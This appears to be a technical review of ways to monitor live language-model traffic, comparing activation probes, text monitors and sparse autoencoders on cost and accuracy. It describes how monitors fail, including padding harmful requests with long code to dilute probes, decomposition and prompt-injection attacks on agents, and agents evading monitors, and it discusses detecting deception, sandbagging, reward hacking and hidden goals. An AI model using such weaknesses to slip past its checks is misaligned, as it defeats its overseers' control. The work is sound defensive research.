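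Cunningham and colleagues introduced the moving-average probe in 2025 because averaging over long inputs diluted harmful content. Their suffix probe addresses the same problem by adding a question that leads the model to gather the relevant evidence at the one token the probe reads.

### Google's tests on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They took short requests, some harmless and some asking for help with cyberattacks, and surrounded them with code from public repositories. The harmful request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They trained every probe, except one version of the attention probe, on only 3,175 short examples, with no long ones. They also set every probe's threshold on short prompts.

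Most of their designs are a little more complicated than the formulas above. A small neural network processes each activation before scoring, and the probe adds together the results of several *heads*, each with its own weights. The design they selected for further tests has ten heads and a ten-token rolling window, and uses attention to weight the tokens in the window.

| Check | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
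|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 13.7% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Moving average (linear) | 11.4% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling window with attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a text monitor | 11.4% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

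These results match the worked example. The mean probe's miss rate on short attacks was within the range of the other checks, but it missed nearly all of the long ones. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would have had little warning, and anyone who knew about the weakness could exploit it by pasting in a large codebase. Text monitors can also fail on long inputs, and the smallest one missed more than half of the long attacks.

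The moving average catches nearly every attack but raises many more false alarms than the rolling window. If 1% of the example service's 10 million daily calls were this long and harmless, the moving average would flag about 13,500 of them a day, compared with about 1,200 for the rolling window. In conversations of several turns, the moving average missed only 5% of attacks but flagged 75% of harmless discussions about security.

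Small differences in the missed-attack column mean very little. The researchers discarded long attacks whose core request also appeared in the training data, which reduced 2,147 prompts to 436. Nearly all of the published miss rates match whole numbers out of 231, so the final test set was probably about that size. If so, the selected probe missed seven attacks and the moving average missed four. The false-alarm rates are based on 812 harmless prompts, and the rolling window's advantage is real, with 10 false alarms against 110.

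The moving average might also do better with different settings. Kramár and colleagues tested it only with α = 0.5, on a probe trained to score the mean of a whole prompt. A smaller α would smooth over more tokens, and a separate threshold for long prompts could remove some false alarms, but either change might make the probe miss more attacks.

### Training on long prompts instead

A developer can also keep the attention probe and train it on long prompts. This reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much.

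The extra overhead comes mainly from moving data. In the example model, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up 6.5 gigabytes, so a dozen prompts would nearly fill an 80-gigabyte accelerator. Google's standard method loads the whole training set into memory and makes 1,000 passes over it. With long prompts, the researchers instead had to keep swapping batches in and out of memory, which required a custom data pipeline. Reading all 42 layers would take about 270 gigabytes per prompt.

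The factor of 22 matters because the researchers trained many probes. It might be tolerable for a single probe, since training one is a small expense for a company like Google. But the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. They also had AlphaEvolve, an automated system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, generate and test about 2,500 designs. The factor applies to all of this training, and to retraining for each new version of the model.

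Training on long prompts helped little. On the paper's overall error measure, which gives most weight to false alarms on everyday traffic, the attention probe trained on long prompts scored 2.38%. The selected rolling-window probe scored 2.64% and the best design from AlphaEvolve scored 2.53%, both trained only on short material. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of random starting point.

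### Judging a response while the model writes it

Google's probes read what the user sends, but some attacks become obvious only when the model starts to reply. Some of Anthropic's testers hid a harmful question by scattering it across functions in a block of code and asking the model to put the pieces together. Others had the model answer in code words that looked harmless when read without the prompt.

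To counter this, Cunningham and colleagues replaced two text classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the response, with a single classifier that judged the response in light of the prompt. Testers then found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, roughly half the earlier rate of 13 in 695,000, though two is too few for a precise estimate. A probe on the response gets this context without extra work, because the model's activations for each new token already depend on the prompt.

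Reading the response also lets the server stop generation early. With the scores from the worked example, a 16-token average rises above zero after four harmful tokens. If the harmful part of a 500-token reply starts at token 100, the server could stop at about token 104 instead of finding the problem after the user has received the whole reply.

Training a probe to do this is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. A probe trained to predict the label at every token would learn to give that shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

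Anthropic's solution has two parts. The first is to average the scores over the last M tokens, so that one odd token can't condemn a reply:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}s_{t-k}$$

The second is to weight the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, towards the places where the probe is most confident of harm:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t a_t\,\mathrm{BCE}(y,\bar z_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

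Here y is the label of the exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. A τ near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very large τ weights every position equally. Anthropic used M = 16 and τ = 1.

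Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 scored positions: 90 in a harmless opening, with an average score of −4, and ten in a harmful part, with an average of +3. An unweighted loss averages 3.6 per position, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would teach the probe to treat harmless text as suspicious. With the weights, the opening counts for less than 1% of the total and the loss falls to 0.08, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

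In a harmless exchange, the weights have the opposite effect. If 99 positions score −4 and one scores +3, the unweighted loss is only 0.05, because the 99 correct scores dilute the mistake. The weighted loss is 2.8. The higher loss reflects what happens on a live service, where a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

In tests on the recorded attacks, the probe let through the most attacks with neither smoothing nor weighting, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The method also beat a loss based on the highest score so far, which can be hard to train because only one position at a time guides updates to the probe's weights.

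Anthropic's researchers cut off the exchanges in these tests at 20,000 tokens. That is long enough to make a mean probe fail, but much shorter than the prompts on which Google's moving-average probe raised many false alarms. Google didn't test whether its probes could flag a response partway through.

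## Which misbehaviour do cheap probes catch, and which do they miss?

Probes need labelled examples, and some kinds of misbehaviour are easier to label than others. A request to write malware is fairly easy to label, because a person can tell by reading it. A conversation that might lead to serious harm is harder to label, because reasonable people disagree about how much is at stake. It is hardest to label cases where a model lies or hides what it can do, because the label depends on why the model wrote what it did, which the text may not reveal.

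### Requests for help with cyberattacks

Cyber misuse is one of the easier cases for probes, though some requests are ambiguous. A request to find a hole in a company's network can come from an attacker or from a tester the company hired. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse for their Gemini probes partly because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work.

Their selected rolling-window probe did as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short, plainly worded attacks, but it fell behind on two other kinds.

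| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | In the probe's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plainly worded | 8.6% | 8.6% | Yes |
| Spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | Yes |
| Rewritten by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% | No |

The probe's training data contained no rewritten attacks, which probably explains part of the gap in the last row, since Flash needs no training examples. The data did include attacks spread over several turns, but the probe still missed about twice as many of these as Flash did. The test conversations came from a different distribution than the training ones, so training on some examples of a kind of attack isn't enough to make a probe reliable on it.

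The probe's miss rate also depends on its threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but flag more harmless calls. Flash returns a verdict rather than a score, so an operator can adjust it only by changing its instructions. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions and found no significant improvement.

On the example service, four of the ten bad calls a day are requests for help with a cyberattack. If all four are short and plainly worded, the probe and Flash each catch about 3.7 on average. If all four resemble the rewritten attacks, the probe catches 2.3 and Flash 3.2. Users can weaken the signal a probe relies on by adapting to the probe, and so can pressure during the model's own training.

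### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) aimed to detect any conversation in which the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, such as a chatbot giving medical or investment advice. This category is broader than misuse, and most conversations in it involve no misbehaviour, but an operator might want to examine them more closely than the rest.

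GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked for them directly, the examples relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages for each one in a range of tones, lengths, styles and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped messages with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8.

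They then used a simple classifier, whose only input was which words a message contained, to remove messages where words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the answer. Without this step, a probe could have scored well just by recognising such words.

The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers tested them on about 6,500 examples, half of them high-stakes, from six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations with assistants, and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

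The probes had about the same AUROC as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes examples, and the best text monitor caught 55%. A check can have a good AUROC and still do poorly at a low false positive rate, because AUROC is its recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Most of those rates would produce too many false alarms for an operator with millions of harmless calls.

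Suppose 1% of the example service's 10 million daily calls are high-stakes. At these rates, the probe would correctly flag 43,000 calls and falsely flag 99,000. The text monitor would correctly flag 55,000, with the same number of false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects the user, though a probe could still be used to select calls for another check to examine.

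GPT-4o labelled the test examples as well as the training ones, so a recall of 43% partly measures how well the probe reproduces GPT-4o's labels. Hand labels for some of the examples mostly agreed with GPT-4o's. The tests also left out ambiguous examples, which a live service can't do, so both the probe and the text monitors would probably do worse on real conversations.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run to their training data significantly improved their accuracy. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B used as a text monitor. The synthetic examples remained useful even alongside 256 real ones.

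Collecting 32 examples is easy for medical advice, which people ask for every day, but much harder for rare misbehaviour. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so a similar set for the example service would need 16 bad calls. If one call in a million is bad, a reviewer picking calls at random would have to read about 16 million to find that many.

### Misconduct by the model itself

McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as evidence that probes can detect deception. How well any such result applies to a live service depends on where the deceptive examples came from. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed when they didn't, it may be lying or it may have misread the output. The wording can be identical in both cases, so nobody can reliably label the report from the text alone.

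Developers can get around this by producing the misconduct themselves, but each method gives the probe something easier to detect than the misconduct.

| Misconduct | How a developer can produce examples | What the probe may learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Tell the model to lie, or give it a role in which lying pays | The instruction, or a topic such as secrets or fraud |
| Deliberate underperformance | Tell the model to fail a test, or train it to fail certain questions | The instruction, or not knowing the answer |
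| Reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task) | Collect solutions that pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones | Difficult tasks or unusual code |
| Hidden goals | Train a chosen goal into a copy of the model | Side effects of that particular training |

The simplest way to get examples of misbehaviour is to tell the model to misbehave. OpenAI did this when it instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in order to test a text monitor. This is a problem for probes because the activations of every later token can carry information about the instruction. If all the deceptive examples begin with an instruction to lie and all the honest ones with an instruction to tell the truth, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting which instruction was given. It might then miss a model that lies without being told to.

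A developer can test whether a probe detects lying itself by running it on examples in which the model was told to lie but told the truth. A probe that flags these is detecting the instruction. Similarly, if it flags an honest summary of *Othello*, it is detecting deception as a topic.

Reward hacking is easier to label than the others, because a program can run hidden tests and record which solutions fail. But some of those failures are honest mistakes, so someone still has to separate them from the hacks. Hidden goals are the hardest to label. A developer can train a goal into a model and measure how well a probe finds it, but nobody will know whether the same probe would find a goal that arose by accident until another method, such as a circuit audit, finds real cases.

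### Separating the behaviour from the topic

One way to rule out that a check is only detecting the topic is to compare different responses to the same prompt. Guan and colleagues tried this with 1,250 responses from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers. For 82 prompts, the model gave harmful help in some responses and not in others. The checks had to predict from the reasoning, before the answer appeared, whether the answer would be harmful.

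The table gives AUROC first across all responses, then only between responses to the same prompt. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Qwen3Guard is the 4-billion-parameter text monitor from the researchers' other tests, and they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter monitor themselves.

| Check | What it read | All responses | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Prompt | 0.51 | 0.50 |
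| Rolling probe | Activations from the prompt and reasoning | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned 7B monitor | Text of the prompt and reasoning | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text of the prompt and reasoning | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The rolling probe scored slightly higher than the text monitors across all responses, but much lower among responses to the same prompt, even though both used the same reasoning. Part of its overall score probably came from recognising prompts that tended to produce harmful answers. It still did better than chance within a prompt, so it was detecting something beyond the topic.

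This test measured whether the model helped with a harmful request, not whether it was deceptive. The probe read activations from a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, as it replayed the text, and a probe on the 4B model's own activations might have done better. Still, a probe can get a high overall AUROC partly by relying on the topic. Developers can run the same comparison for lying or sabotage on any task where a model misbehaves only some of the time.

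### Does reading activations beat reading text?

In the main experiment by Guan and colleagues, the probes read Qwen2.5-32B's activations as it wrote the test responses under two known jailbreaks, so no replay was needed. The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection with safety labels, and fine-tuned the 7B text monitor on the same number from the same source. They used Qwen3Guard as Alibaba released it.

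Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled responses harmful only if they gave usable help. Its labels matched those of one of the paper's authors on 98.6% of 624 sampled responses. The harmless responses were also replies to jailbreak attempts, so a check couldn't succeed just by recognising a dangerous subject.

The first three columns of results below are for complete responses, with thresholds set to allow 1% false positives on a small calibration set. The last three are for *streaming*, in which each check rescored the response every 32 characters and could raise an alarm at any point.

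| Check | AUROC | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught, streaming | Harmless flagged, streaming | Typical position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned 7B monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

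On complete responses, the text monitors were clearly better. The rolling probe and the fine-tuned monitor caught the same share of harmful responses, but the probe flagged about 33 of the 483 harmless ones and the monitor flagged one. Their training sets were the same size, so extra data can't explain the difference.

In streaming, the fine-tuned monitor fell to last place, perhaps because it had been trained only on complete responses. Qwen3Guard caught 328 of the 346 harmful responses and the rolling probe caught 316. The probe raised fewer false alarms, flagging 3 of 172 harmless responses compared with 10 for Qwen3Guard. An operator who cuts off replies automatically might reasonably prefer the probe, although the size of its advantage is uncertain because the counts are so small.

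Qwen3Guard also raised alarms earlier than the rolling probe. In a 500-token reply, the probe's typical first alarm would come at about token 72 and Qwen3Guard's at about token 17. An alarm that early may be a reaction to the request rather than the reply. Guan and colleagues caution that an alarm's position doesn't show whether it came before the harmful content.

In the replay tests, the text monitors were more accurate than the probes on complete responses from the 4B reasoning model, even though only the probes had access to the model's hidden reasoning. In streaming, the two approaches performed about equally on that model. The rolling probe caught 59% of harmful responses and flagged 5.8% of harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 60% and flagged 8.3%.

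Other studies report better results for probes. Kramár and colleagues found their best probes comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro overall, and better than the smaller Flash Lite. This is consistent with the probe's higher miss rates on multi-turn and rewritten attacks, because their overall measure weights false alarms heavily. Anthropic's all-layer probe also nearly matched the larger of the company's two separate classifiers.

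McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with text monitors that did worse than the probe, and the combination beat both. This suggests that probes and text monitors make different mistakes, so a probe can add information even where it is less accurate than a text monitor.

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared different checks. Guan and colleagues used probes on one layer, while Anthropic found that reading every layer reduced missed attacks. McKenzie and colleagues' probes beat small text monitors and generally lost to large ones. An operator choosing between a probe and a text monitor needs to compare the probe with the text monitor it could afford to run.

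The labels also favour text monitors. Guan et al. and McKenzie et al. both used a language model to read the text and label which examples were harmful or high-stakes. Another language model reading the same text has all the information it needs to reproduce those labels. Tests labelled this way can't measure what activations reveal beyond the text.

### Text monitors on unfamiliar kinds of misuse

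Text monitors can also fail on behaviour that their developers didn't prepare them for. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested text monitors, but not probes, on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. A version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tool calls.

The transcripts cover two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent, such as drafting an email about a security update, sending it to employees and saving their replies, which contain passwords. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

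The researchers ran one Gemma model with several sets of instructions, along with two *guard models*, which are text monitors trained to sort content into safety categories. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of attack.

| Text monitor | Decomposition | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, judging the intent of the tasks so far | 0.961 | 0.521 |
| Gemma, judging the agent's current action | 0.953 | 0.985 |
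| Gemma, judging the current action without seeing earlier messages | 0.909 | 0.921 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.913 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 0.897 | 0.634 |

The first two rows use the same model, and both versions read the whole conversation so far. Asking about the agent's action instead of the purpose of the tasks raised the score on injections from near chance to almost perfect. The researchers only had to rewrite the instructions, which is an advantage over probes, but someone still had to know that injections were a problem.

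Guard models are less flexible. Qwen3Guard did poorly on injections, although a smaller version of it was the most accurate check in Guan and colleagues' test of harmful responses. Its categories cover harmful content, and none fits an agent following an instruction its user never gave. A probe trained on harmful content could easily have the same gap.

Some probes target injections. Pramod and colleagues mention Task Tracker, a 2024 detector that fits a linear probe to the change in a model's activations after the model reads outside data. Labels are fairly easy to get because a tester who plants an instruction knows where it is.

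### What more compute buys

Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, but they didn't hold compute equal. Their results show that accuracy sometimes depends little on compute. On injections, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 0.81 when it judged the agent's actions, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, scored 0.61 when it judged the intent of the tasks.

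Asking the monitor to reason step by step also used many more tokens for little or no improvement. On decomposition attacks, Gemma produced 49 to 80 times as many output tokens, and its AUROC rose by 0.013 to 0.036, depending on the instructions. Qwen3.6 produced 38 to 113 times as many and did slightly worse with every set of instructions.

The compute a monitor uses also depends on how often it reads the conversation. One of the decomposition transcripts has 72 messages. If each were 100 tokens long, reading the transcript once would take 7,200 input tokens, while rereading the conversation so far after every message would take about 263,000. Caching can avoid much of this repeated work, and a probe on the agent's own activations avoids all of it.

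A false-positive rate of 10% is high for the example service, where it would produce a million false alarms a day. It makes more sense for a company running a few thousand agent tasks, but even there a monitor might catch much less misbehaviour at a stricter threshold.

### Refusals and early alarms

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors were reacting to what the agent did or to the subject of the conversation. They copied harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. The original and the copy are identical up to that point.

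Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these refusals on most models, at thresholds that should have flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Monitors that judged the intent of the tasks flagged between 82% and 99% on nearly every model. Most of them also rated the refusal message itself at least 8 out of 10 for suspicion. Mentioning fraud seems to have been enough to raise the score, even in a message declining to help with it. Topic can therefore mislead text monitors as well as probes, and paired transcripts like these would be a good test for probes.

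Even when a transcript is clearly harmful, people and models can disagree about where the harm begins. Claude Opus 5 labelled the first harmful step in the decomposition transcripts. A second model labelled 40 of them, and the two chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of those 40.

Timing matters for checks that are meant to stop an agent before it completes an attack. The best monitor caught 93% of decomposition attacks, but its first alarm came between the first harmful step and the completion of the attack in only half of them. Nearly all the other first alarms came before the first harmful step. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, which their labelling rules don't count as harm. Some of those alarms might still be useful to an operator.

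Text monitors have had much more trouble when the agent is the attacker. Pramod and colleagues report results on SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of attacks by agents trying to evade monitoring. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, with a false positive rate of 1%, had ten attempts at each of the 40 attacks and never caught 20 of them. An internals check would be most valuable in cases like these, but a probe would need labelled examples of the behaviour to train on, and the text monitor can't supply examples of attacks it misses.

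## What does it cost to run sparse autoencoders on live traffic, and what does it buy?

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from ordinary unlabelled text, so some of them might respond to misbehaviour that nobody has collected examples of. Many features also have descriptions that a reviewer can read. Both properties would be useful on live traffic, but an SAE needs far more computation and memory than a probe and detects less in most published comparisons.

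### What the encoder computes

A check needs only the SAE's encoder. For each feature, the encoder multiplies the 3,584 numbers in a token's activation x by that feature's own weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. If the result is above the feature's threshold, the encoder keeps it. Otherwise it sets the feature to zero:

$$a_i=w_i^{\top}x+b_i,\qquad z_i=\begin{cases}a_i & \text{if } a_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

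An SAE probe then takes a weighted sum of the features $z_i$, just as a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

Computing one feature activation $a_i$ takes as much arithmetic as running a one-layer linear probe, so encoding with a 16,384-feature SAE takes as much as running 16,384 probes. That is about 59 million multiplications and as many additions, or 117 million FLOPs per token. Gemma-2-9B, the example model, uses 18.5 billion FLOPs per token, so encoding one layer adds about 0.6% to the model's compute.

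| SAE on the example model | Extra arithmetic | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, one layer | 0.6% | 117 MB |
| 131,072 features, one layer | 5% | 940 MB |
| 1,048,576 features, one layer | 41% | 7.5 GB |
| 16,384 features, all 42 layers | 27% | 4.9 GB (4.6 GiB) |

The wider SAEs may not be worth the extra compute for detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) trained probes on SAEs of all three widths and found that width made little difference to accuracy.

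On the example service, encoding one layer of every call takes as much arithmetic as serving about 64,000 extra calls a day. Encoding all 42 layers takes as much as serving 2.7 million extra calls a day, which adds 27% to the service's arithmetic. A 4-billion-parameter text monitor would add 43%, while the all-layer linear probe takes the same arithmetic as serving 160 extra calls a day.

An SAE adds the same percentage of compute to a large model as to a small one. If the SAE has c features for every number in the activation, encoding L layers of width d takes 2cLd² FLOPs per token. The model itself takes roughly 24Ld², so the SAE adds about c/12 of the model's compute. The percentage a linear probe adds shrinks as models get wider.

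Training an SAE also takes a lot of compute. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained one with about half a million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The example service handles 10 billion tokens a day, so running the example model once over that much text would take as much arithmetic as two weeks of traffic. Collecting activations for a linear probe from 70,000 labelled prompts takes 0.7% of the arithmetic for one day of traffic. An operator can use one SAE for many checks, and for some open models it can download a trained one. But a company with its own closed model has to train the SAE itself, and probably retrain it when the model changes.

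### Computing only the features a check uses

A server can avoid most of the computation. In the formula above, each feature has its own threshold, so the server can compute any one feature and ignore the rest. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the k largest values of $a_i$ for each token. This doesn't work with TopK because the server has to compute all the values to find the largest. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE with TopK and then switched to a threshold, which let them compute features separately.

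The SAE probes that Spanioli and David use as a baseline rely on an average of 265 features each. Computing only those features takes 1.9 million FLOPs per token, about 0.01% of the model's arithmetic. The developer needs the full encoder only during training, to find out which features are useful.

This works less well with many checks, because a thousand probes that each use a different set of 265 features will together use nearly all of the 16,384. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a two-level SAE that could help an operator that needs many features. It computes a set of broad features first, then computes narrower ones only under the broad features that are active. The first level accounts for nearly all the arithmetic, so a version with 2,048 broad features would need roughly an eighth of the arithmetic of the 16,384-feature encoder.

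GATEWATCH, Spanioli and David's system, cuts the number of features per check to about four. To build a check, it runs 1,024 labelled examples through the model and the SAEs for all 42 layers. It then records whether each feature fired on the last token, on any token, and on at least two tokens, which gives about 2 million possible yes-or-no inputs. It ranks these by how much more often each is true for one label than for the other, and keeps a short list.

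From that list, GATEWATCH builds a rule out of logic gates. A spam rule might say "an offer appears anywhere AND the message doesn't end with a name". The researchers tried three ways of building rules:

- Search tries many formulas and keeps those that classify the examples well.
- Compile trains an ordinary classifier on the yes-or-no inputs, converts it into gates with chip-design software, and removes gates that matter little.
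- Train adjusts a network of soft gates by gradient descent, then replaces each with the nearest real gate.

Search was the most accurate on average, though each method won on some tasks.

A rule has at most five gates with two inputs each, so it has at most six inputs and 64 possible input combinations. GATEWATCH stores the verdict for each combination in a 64-bit table, so applying the rule takes one lookup. Nearly all the remaining work is computing the features. For an average of 3.8 features, this takes about 14,000 multiply-adds per token, less than a tenth of what an all-layer linear probe needs.

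### A thousand checks on one accelerator

Spanioli and David tested how many checks a server can run at once, using the same setup as their test of 1,000 linear probes (vLLM on one Nvidia A100). The "trimmed SAE" in the table below computes only the features its probes use. The small neural networks read activations directly. Throughput, cache capacity and the change in the 99th-percentile time per output token are relative to vLLM with no checks.

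| 1,000 checks | Weights | Memory per open request | KV-cache capacity | Throughput | Slowest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 20, last token** | | | | | |
| Full SAE | 121 MB | none | 98.7% | 95.8% | +4.4% |
| GATEWATCH | 27 MB | none | 99.9% | 97.6% | +1.0% |
| **All layers, last token** | | | | | |
| Small neural networks | 4.8 GB | none | 86.8% | 84.9% | +16.8% |
| Full SAE | 4.9 GB | none | 82.8% | 80.3% | not run |
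| Trimmed SAE | 1.6 GB | none | 90.3% | 84.8% | +11.0% |
| GATEWATCH | 31 MB | none | 99.8% | 97.5% | +4.4% |
| **All layers, all tokens** | | | | | |
| Small neural networks | 4.8 GB | 602 KB | 68.5% | 81.3% | +23.7% |
| Trimmed SAE | 1.6 GB | 450 KB | 72.2% | 66.1% | +95.5% |
| GATEWATCH | 28 MB | 1 KB | 99.8% | 97.1% | +5.5% |

The full SAE is missing from the last group because it didn't fit in memory. Processing all layers and tokens would have needed about 10 gigabytes at each step for the features alone.

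At 66.1% of normal throughput, the operator needs about 51% more accelerators to serve the same traffic. With GATEWATCH, it needs 3% more. Running the full SAE on all layers requires 25% more, close to the 27% increase in arithmetic. Running it on one layer, though, cut throughput by 4.2%, several times the 0.6% expected from the extra arithmetic.

The trimmed SAE's 95.5% slowdown partly reflects the load the researchers chose. The server could handle 11.2 requests a second without any checks and about 8.2 (73.6% as many) with the trimmed SAE. They measured the slowdown at 8 requests a second, when the server running the trimmed SAE was almost at its limit and requests would have started to delay each other. The difference between the trimmed SAE and GATEWATCH would probably be smaller at a lighter load.

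GATEWATCH's speed advantage is much smaller over linear probes than over SAEs. Running a thousand streamed linear probes on all layers and tokens preserved 95.8% of throughput, so an operator would have little reason to switch from linear probes to GATEWATCH for speed alone.

These tests measured computing overhead, not accuracy. The researchers trained only 48 of the thousand rules and made the rest by copying those and swapping in other features. Their all-layer SAE probes and neural networks had random weights. They tested only one model on one type of accelerator.

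### How accurate and how readable are the rules?

Spanioli and David compared the checks on the same 24 text-classification tasks they had used to compare layers. The GATEWATCH figures are for rules that the search method built with at most five gates.

| Check | What it could read | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.8% |
| SAE probe, all 16,384 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.7% |
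| GATEWATCH | Layer 20, last token | 74.0% |
| GATEWATCH | All layers and tokens | 80.5% |

GATEWATCH scored 1.17 points below the SAE probe when it had access to the whole model, a gap that could be due to chance. It scored 7.64 points below the probe when both had the same access. The SAE probe might also improve if it could read more layers and tokens, but the researchers didn't test that.

The logic gates themselves don't seem to reduce accuracy. Four standard types of classifier given the same few features scored between 80.4% and 80.6%. The limit on accuracy is how much information four or so yes-or-no features can carry.

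GATEWATCH did best on tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text, such as spotting spam or clickbait. It beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.6 points on 13 such tasks. It trailed by 5.6 points on 11 tasks that require comparing statements or reasoning, and did worst on telling true answers from false ones. Detecting many kinds of model misconduct probably belongs in the second group. For instance, detecting a lie requires comparing the model's report with the information the model has.

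The rule was 98.8% accurate at recognising AI-generated text, but always guessing the more common class would be just as accurate, because 98.8% of the test examples belong to it.

Reviewers can read every rule in full, which they can't do with 3,584 weights, but a readable rule may still make little sense. The rule for routing support tickets to human resources includes a feature described as employment discrimination and related legal terms, which is reasonable. The rule for recognising grammatical sentences uses features described as financial growth and legal evidence. It was 80% accurate, better than any of the ordinary probes, but the descriptions don't explain why. Either the descriptions are wrong or the rule relies on a quirk of the dataset. Spanioli and David didn't test whether people make better decisions with these rules than with a linear probe's largest weights.

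### Do SAE features improve detection?

The linear probe's lead over the SAE probe in that table comes from Kantamneni and colleagues. Spanioli and David reused the tasks and baseline results from that study. The original study covered 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. All the main results come from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

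Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether developers benefit from having SAE probes available. For each of 113 datasets, they chose whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on a separate test set. They then repeated the process with SAE probes as an additional option. They chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but the average test AUROC fell slightly, because the method that does best on validation data can still do worse on test data.

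The researchers expected SAEs to do better when training data was poor. They tried as few as two training examples, sets in which only 5% of examples belonged to one class, and sets with up to half the labels flipped. On average, SAE probes didn't help in any of these conditions. Linear probes also generalised better on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training ones, such as examples in another language.

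The result for scarce examples matters most for rare misbehaviour, because a developer may have only a handful of real cases. It is evidence against the idea that a few readable features can make up for missing labels. But none of these tests used a base rate nearly as low as a live service's. Even at 5% of the examples, the rarer class is 50,000 times as common as bad calls on the example service.

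In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, a task closer to monitoring. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using about 4,000 examples, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a dangerous request with an added instruction to list synonyms for its words.

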